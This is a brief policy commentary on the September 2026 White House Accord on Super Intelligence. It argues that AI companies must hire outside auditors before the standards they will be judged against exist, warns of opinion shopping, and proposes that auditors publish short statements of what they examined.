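On September 29, 2026, the administration and leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

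The companies are therefore due to choose their auditors a month before the common standards exist. An auditor hired in December could start learning how a company works, but could not yet judge it against those standards. Each company also hires its own auditor, which creates the risk of opinion shopping that Staufer and colleagues described.

Neither deadline concerns publication. If the auditors report only to the companies or to the White House, officials will gain another private source of evidence that readers of system cards cannot check. Each auditor could change that by publishing a short statement that lists the models and controls it examined, the evidence it could not see, and any promised tests the company had failed to run.
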